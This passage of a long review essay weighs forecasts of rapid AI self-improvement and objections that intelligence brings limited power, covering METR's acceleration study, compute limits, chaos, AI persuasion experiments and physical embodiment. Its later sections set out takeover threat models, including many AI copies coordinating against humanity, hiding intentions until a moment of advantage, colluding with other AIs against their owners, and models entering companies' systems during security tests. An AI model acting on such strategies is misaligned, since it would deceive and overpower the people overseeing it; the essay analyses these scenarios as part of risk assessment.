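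METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that different ways of analyzing the tests give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

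Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR also reported finding no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted that analysis. The analysis would have been the most useful part for assessing the objections in this section.

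If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that, according to Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as software, so software progress has to be perhaps two to three times as fast. If labor and experimental compute matter about equally to software progress, the speed-up in labor has to be the square of that, or about four to nine times. That speed-up has to keep rising to hold the new pace, because researchers use up the easy ideas faster. Cotra roughly guesses that it now has to be tenfold. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about twelvefold.

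These results disprove the claim that there is no sign of AI improving AI, but they don't show that λ is greater than β. When AI first takes over research tasks, R jumps and progress speeds up whichever is greater. If β is greater, progress slows again once AI does all the research and improvements become harder to find. A year of data from one company isn't enough to distinguish the start of an explosion from a temporary boost.

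### Forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, took METR's findings as a reason to expect an explosion soon. It forecasts two milestones. The first, a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), is roughly an AI good enough that a company would choose it alone over the best human researchers working without AI. The second, top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), matches or exceeds the top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks.

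In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, had forecast less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. He had put the chance of SAR before 2029 at 50%. After METR's report, all the forecasters thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

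Lifland and colleagues tried several methods. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave SAR by the end of 2027, and extending the employees' own reports of their speed-up gave mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to scenarios that matched METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. The methods are less independent than they look, since most rely on figures from Anthropic. The group also had no firm explanation of why its earlier model had failed, which is a good reason to distrust the new dates, as they could be too early or too late.

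Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, considers the new forecasts broadly reasonable but puts SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

### Tadepalli's reply

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely accepted METR's conclusions, then changed his mind. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause of the acceleration, but not faster growth in the compute used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In a later post, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50% after accounting for the growth in experiment compute.

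Tadepalli also doubts the speed-ups that employees report. Under Greenblatt's formula, making every researcher seven times as fast multiplies software progress by 7^0.55, or about 2.9. Losing 91% of the compute for experiments would cancel that gain, since 0.09^0.45 is about 0.34. So if the reports were accurate, Anthropic should prefer losing nine tenths of its experimental compute to losing its best models, and Tadepalli suspects that its researchers would disagree. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 30% of their team's compute to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2, which implies that the newest AI makes them only about 1.3 times as fast.

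The OpenAI figure underestimates AI's total contribution because it leaves out what researchers had already gained from GPT-5.2. Tadepalli also infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives and has not seen the company's accounts. Still, the argument is a good reason to doubt the 80%. If AI's help led Anthropic to buy more chips, AI is also indirectly responsible for part of the extra compute's effect, but the company cannot keep increasing its compute as easily as it can run a better model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how the company allocates compute, which would help settle the matter.

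The blogger nostalgebraist has a different explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, suggests that Anthropic got the same boost a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also attributed an industry-wide acceleration to reasoning models. METR's view that other factors mattered more in late 2025 is partly compatible with this. A one-time change in training methods could explain the jump without giving any reason to expect another.

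Tadepalli's other main objection concerns the step from SAR to TED-AI. People with long timelines often accept that AI will speed up AI research, but they doubt that better AI research is enough to produce an AI that excels at everything else. Developers would also need data from other fields, which is scarce and takes time to collect. An automated researcher can run thousands of experiments on training methods, but it can't quickly find out whether a business strategy worked over five years. METR's report isn't evidence either way on this point, because METR studied only whether AI speeds up AI research.

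### Money, electricity and chips

The interviewee who pictured an AI trying to get past credit card controls was probably right that it would struggle to pay for its own growth, but companies paid for that growth instead. Revenue at the leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at an annualized rate of 8-fold in 2026, according to Todd (2026) in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. Investors supplied much of the remaining money. In early November, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic's planned share sale could be the largest ever.

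Worldwide capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. The largest AI companies plan projects that cost far more than their current profits. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) nevertheless concluded from Anthropic's expansion that money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But the money depends on investors' confidence, and a financial crisis could still slow data center construction.

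Electricity has not stopped growth so far either. OpenAI's data centers had a capacity of about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. Epoch AI equates OpenAI's disclosed capacity to 1.7 million H100s, the Nvidia chip introduced in 2022. The interviewee who said that an AGI might need megawatts had the scale of an individual system roughly right but underestimated how much power companies would be willing to buy, since one company now uses more than a thousand megawatts.

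The claim that silicon could never run anything as complex as a human mind without incredible amounts of power looks weaker. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the figure used earlier for the brain, and draws about 700 watts, about as much as a microwave oven. The brain uses about 20 watts, so if that estimate for the brain is right, a single chip already matches its raw calculation at 35 times the power. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, and matching the calculation does not reproduce the mind. Even so, efficiency alone does not make AGI impractical.

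The objection that manufacturing will limit the speed of self-improvement has held up best. Even if an AI could design a better chip in an afternoon, it would still have to wait for somebody to produce it. A few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, and a new factory takes years to build and equip. Data centers also have to wait for power plants, transformers and grid connections.

Spending cannot keep multiplying at its recent pace for long. A trillion dollars is nearly 1% of the world's annual economic output, and three doublings would bring that to about 7%. Epoch AI therefore thinks a large acceleration in chip production would require dramatic economic changes. A single company's compute could grow faster than the total for a while if it outbid others, since most AI compute probably does not go to developing and running the most advanced models.

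These limits make it very unlikely that computing power could grow a thousandfold in a few months. They do not rule out a fast takeoff through better software on existing chips, the case Davidson's models describe. A shortage of chips might also slow that kind of takeoff, depending on how well research labor can replace experiments, but Whitfill and Wu's two estimates do not settle how well it can.

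## The claim that intelligence gives limited power

A fast takeoff would matter less if a very capable AI still could not do much in the world. Several interviewees expected this, because they thought luck, cooperation, a physical body or powerful allies matter more than intelligence.

### Chaos

One interviewee in *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* compared the world to the weather, for which models are fairly accurate a day or two ahead but often wrong beyond that. The interviewee called weather a first-order chaotic system and the world a second-order one, which usually means that it reacts to predictions about it, as a stock market does when investors read a forecast. Another thought that intelligence is of limited use because unpredictable factors dominate what happens in the real world.

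In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a weather forecast starts at e and doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches L. This happens after

2 × log₂(L ÷ e) days.

Measuring the weather a thousand times more accurately divides e by 1,000, which adds 2 × log₂(1,000), or about 20 days, to the forecast. Another thousandfold improvement adds only 20 more. Heninger and Johnson (*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, 2023) conclude from this kind of growth that on some tasks even unlimited intelligence would do little better than people.

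Real weather is harder to predict than the formula suggests. With tenfold better data, the formula gives 6.6 extra days of forecast, but Zhang, Sun and colleagues found at most five in their simulations (*What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, 2019). Further improvements should add less. According to *Physics Today*, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors at smaller scales grow faster, so finer measurements lose their value sooner.

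Meteorologists have long put the limit for detailed forecasts at about two weeks, but that limit may be too short. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) searched for the starting conditions that would have given GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, its best forecasts for 2020. With these conditions, its forecasts had some skill for 33 days. But the search required knowing how the weather had turned out, and nobody knows yet whether forecasters could find such conditions in real time. The same conditions helped a second model much less, so some of the gain came from compensating for GraphCast's flaws.

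The main reply to the chaos argument is that an agent can correct course as it goes, so it does not need to predict far ahead. When *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* appeared on the forum LessWrong, one commenter pointed out that people handle the weather by preparing for whatever comes. A good pinball player likewise keeps the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table. If a deviation from the plan doubles every two days, it grows by about 41% a day. An agent that removes 30% of the deviation each day keeps it from growing without looking more than a day ahead.

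An agent can only correct course if it keeps its access to the system and has enough influence over it, and other people can push back. Chaos therefore rules out some of the wilder stories about superintelligence, such as an AI's chance remark leading through a long chain of events to human extinction, but it offers much less protection against an opponent that adapts. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* adds that the argument proves too much, since people manage to carry out plans in the same chaotic world.

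Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, make a more careful version of the argument. They expect AI to surpass people at programming, hacking and parts of science, where one can judge each piece of work on its own. They think extra intelligence helps much less with strategies that take years to produce results. They also doubt that an AI with long-term plans would have a decisive advantage over people who use AI tools.

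Evidence offered for this claim includes Swedish army entrance tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors scored 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) offers another explanation: if companies also look for charisma, they will sometimes pass over the most intelligent candidate, even if more intelligence would help. The Swedish figures fit both explanations. They also compare people with each other, so they reveal little about an AI far outside the human range.

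### Cooperation and copies

Another interviewee said that people have not become more intelligent in the past 10,000 years, but became powerful by organizing themselves into large groups. The interviewee concluded that a single superintelligent AI, without that background, could never defeat humanity.

Katja Grace made a similar argument in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). A genius in the Stone Age might need all day to fetch water, while an ordinary American can order drinks from another continent, thanks to knowledge, tools and institutions that other people built. Grace also notes that the Manhattan Project took 100,000 people several years, even with John von Neumann, a mathematician famous for his brilliance, working on it. She therefore doubts that an AI somewhat smarter than any human could outdo a whole society's research.

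Holden Karnofsky's answer is that there would be many AIs. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, he assumes an AI that can do roughly what a person working remotely can do. Training an AI takes far more compute than running it, so whoever trained the system could use the same compute to run a huge number of copies. He takes his figures from Cotra's report on biological anchors, choosing values that fit an early arrival, around 2036. Training takes 10³⁰ FLOP, and each copy uses 10¹⁴ FLOP per second:

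10³⁰ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP per second = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 317 million years.

This is enough for 317 million copies to each run for a year, so Karnofsky's "several hundred million" is right. That many copies would equal about 6% of the world's 5 billion working-age people, within his range of 5–10%.

The inputs are much less certain than the arithmetic. If each copy needed 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the figure used earlier for the brain, there would be 32 million copies. The number would be far smaller for language models like today's. By the rule of thumb used earlier for GPT-3, training takes six operations per parameter for each word fragment. Writing a fragment takes about two per parameter, so the size of the model cancels out. If a model trained on 30 trillion fragments and each copy wrote ten per second, the training compute could run about 285,000 copies for a year, roughly a thousandth of Karnofsky's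 figure. Training by trial and error would raise the number, because it uses more compute without increasing the compute needed to run the finished model.

Even 285,000 copies would outnumber the staff of the Manhattan Project, though, and the developer could add more as it bought chips. The interviewee's argument applies to a lone AI but not to a large population of AIs. The copies could also read much of what people have written down. Grace concedes that AI would probably be better than people at absorbing this knowledge and at coordinating. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, contend that existing work answers her objections or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids them. They are largely right on this point, because the case for danger does not need a single AI that outsmarts everybody.

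But the number of copies does not measure their power. Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that the AIs would work together against humanity, and leaves the reasons to later posts. The copies would also start out on servers people own.

### From intelligence to power

Much of Grace's case concerns that last difficulty. Money, allies and legal rights also bring power, and an AI might have none of them. If an AI does valuable work, its owner gets the money. Among people, intelligence brings only a moderate advantage. Grace cites estimates that someone with an IQ of 130 earns roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average intelligence. She also observes that elephants are more intelligent than gnats but do not rule over them.

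The earnings figures measure what intelligence is worth to one person in a society full of other capable people, so they provide little evidence about a large group that is more capable than everybody else. Grace herself wrote that the outcome probably depends on how much thinking the AIs do in total and how much of it they direct at gaining power. She considered the risk a reasonable concern, but did not see how anyone could think disaster overwhelmingly likely.

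Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the distinction more explicit in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They divide intelligence into capability and power, and define power as the ability to change one's environment. According to a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, this division undermines the idea that superintelligent AI would make human labor unnecessary. They expect people and organizations to stay in control, and more and more jobs to consist of directing and supervising AI.

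The objection usefully corrects arguments that treat a high test score as control. It does not show that people will keep their power, because they can give it away. For example, a company that lets AI run its purchasing gives the AI more power without making it more capable.

Narayanan and Kapoor also made testable predictions. They did not expect AI to do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

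### Forecasting

One of Trötzmüller's interviewees was more pessimistic about AI's forecasting. This person said that an AI asked when AGI would arrive might repeat some expert's answer from the internet, but would never make a reasonable prediction of its own, because it would not understand that the question involves many fields.

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI's arrival until AGI arrives, so this example is hard to test. People have also done badly at forecasting AI, so a poor forecast from an AI would not show that it is worse at this than people are.

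The weather model GraphCast is a partial counterexample, because it learned from data on past weather and its forecasts do not simply repeat an expert's answer. But it covers only one field, and the interviewee doubted that AI could handle a question that involves several fields.

### Persuasion

One interviewee thought AI could never get enough practice at deceiving people, reasoning that it learns a skill through millions of attempts and would need simulated human minds to practice on.

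The best evidence on AI's persuasiveness comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy on a scale of 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and could win up to £1,000. The results are in percentage points, compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics:

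| Human persuaders | Change in agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent about eight hours with a tool that let them argue with the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved slightly, but the improvement could have been due to chance.

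The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write at the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

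The researchers instructed commercial models to persuade by providing information, and the models did not need simulated people to practice on. An AI can evidently persuade people without simulating them, though AI Impacts may be right that it could not choose its words that way because brain activity becomes unpredictable in less than a second. At least for ordinary political arguments, the experiments also count against Barak and Edelman, who doubted that intelligence helps much with manipulation and compared it to talking a dog out of a bone.

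Still, changing someone's view of a policy is much easier than getting them to betray their employer or risk their life. Donating to a children's charity isn't against most people's interests either, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion remains untested here.

Warnings can also make AI less persuasive. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies, with 3,208 participants in total, in which people were harder to persuade after being told that someone can instruct a chatbot to persuade them and that it may then give them biased or selective information. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), participants saw the chatbot's instructions to persuade them before the conversation. This reduced persuasion on all 60 policy issues in the study, whereas a simple label had little effect. Disclosure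 only works if somebody knows the chatbot's instructions and is willing to reveal them. Grace described the possibility that people would soon develop better defenses against better ads, though she guessed that AI has a lot of room to outdo people.

### Bodies

Some interviewees thought an AI without a body could do only limited harm. One could not see how it would destroy a desk, and expected people to stop any robots that went wrong. When Trötzmüller suggested that the AI could hire somebody over the internet, an interviewee replied that others would find out, and that the AI would have to convince people to risk their lives. Another thought an AI that could only steal money and crash websites would be less dangerous than a person with a gun.

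Karnofsky replies that an AI could earn money, recruit human allies and operate machines remotely. He asks readers to imagine a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet who wanted to bring down civilization and could use only the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and about AIs without bodies for the same reason. This is a good reply to the claim that an AI could not affect the physical world at all, since many people already affect it from a desk. It includes no estimate of how many people would help an AI whose aims would ruin them.

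Robots would make an AI less dependent on such helpers, but they would have to be very reliable. A robot that succeeds at each step 95% of the time and cannot retry would finish a ten-step job only about 60% of the time.

An AI that eliminated humanity would still need a way to repair power stations and make chips. The newsletter Import AI (2026) says that when AI could sustain itself depends on progress in humanoid robots. The lack of a body is therefore a weak reason to doubt that AI could do serious damage, but a stronger reason to doubt that it could soon survive without people.

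### Resistance

The interviewee who stressed capital and time also expected powerful organizations to resist an AI as soon as they suspected its plans. These organizations would have far greater resources than the AI, which would have to build up its own in secret. The interviewee would worry only if there was a point of no return that people could not detect before passing it. Another interviewee would not believe that a rogue AI was as dangerous as a nuclear arsenal until they saw an AI destroy a city.

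Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but he compares the situation to a revolution, in which opponents of the government mostly behave until they see a chance of winning. In his main scenario, the AIs don't have to gather resources secretly, because companies deploy them throughout the economy for profit. By the time a conflict began, they might already operate much of the equipment that people would need to stop them. This also answers the demand for a destroyed city, because AIs waiting for a good opportunity would have good reason not to attack one early.

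Anthropic, Google and Meta have confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during security tests in 2026. These incidents weaken the assumption that developers will always keep AI under strict control. Neither the incidents nor the results on persuasion are evidence that an AI could resist governments and companies trying to shut it down. The persuasion experiments measured one ability, with people who had agreed to take part and were not trying to stop the AI.

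Whether resistance would succeed also depends on which side other capable AIs help. Barak and Edelman expect people to have AI tools of their own, which could help them secure computer systems against attack. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power between companies or countries offers no protection if their AIs cooperate with each other instead of with their owners.
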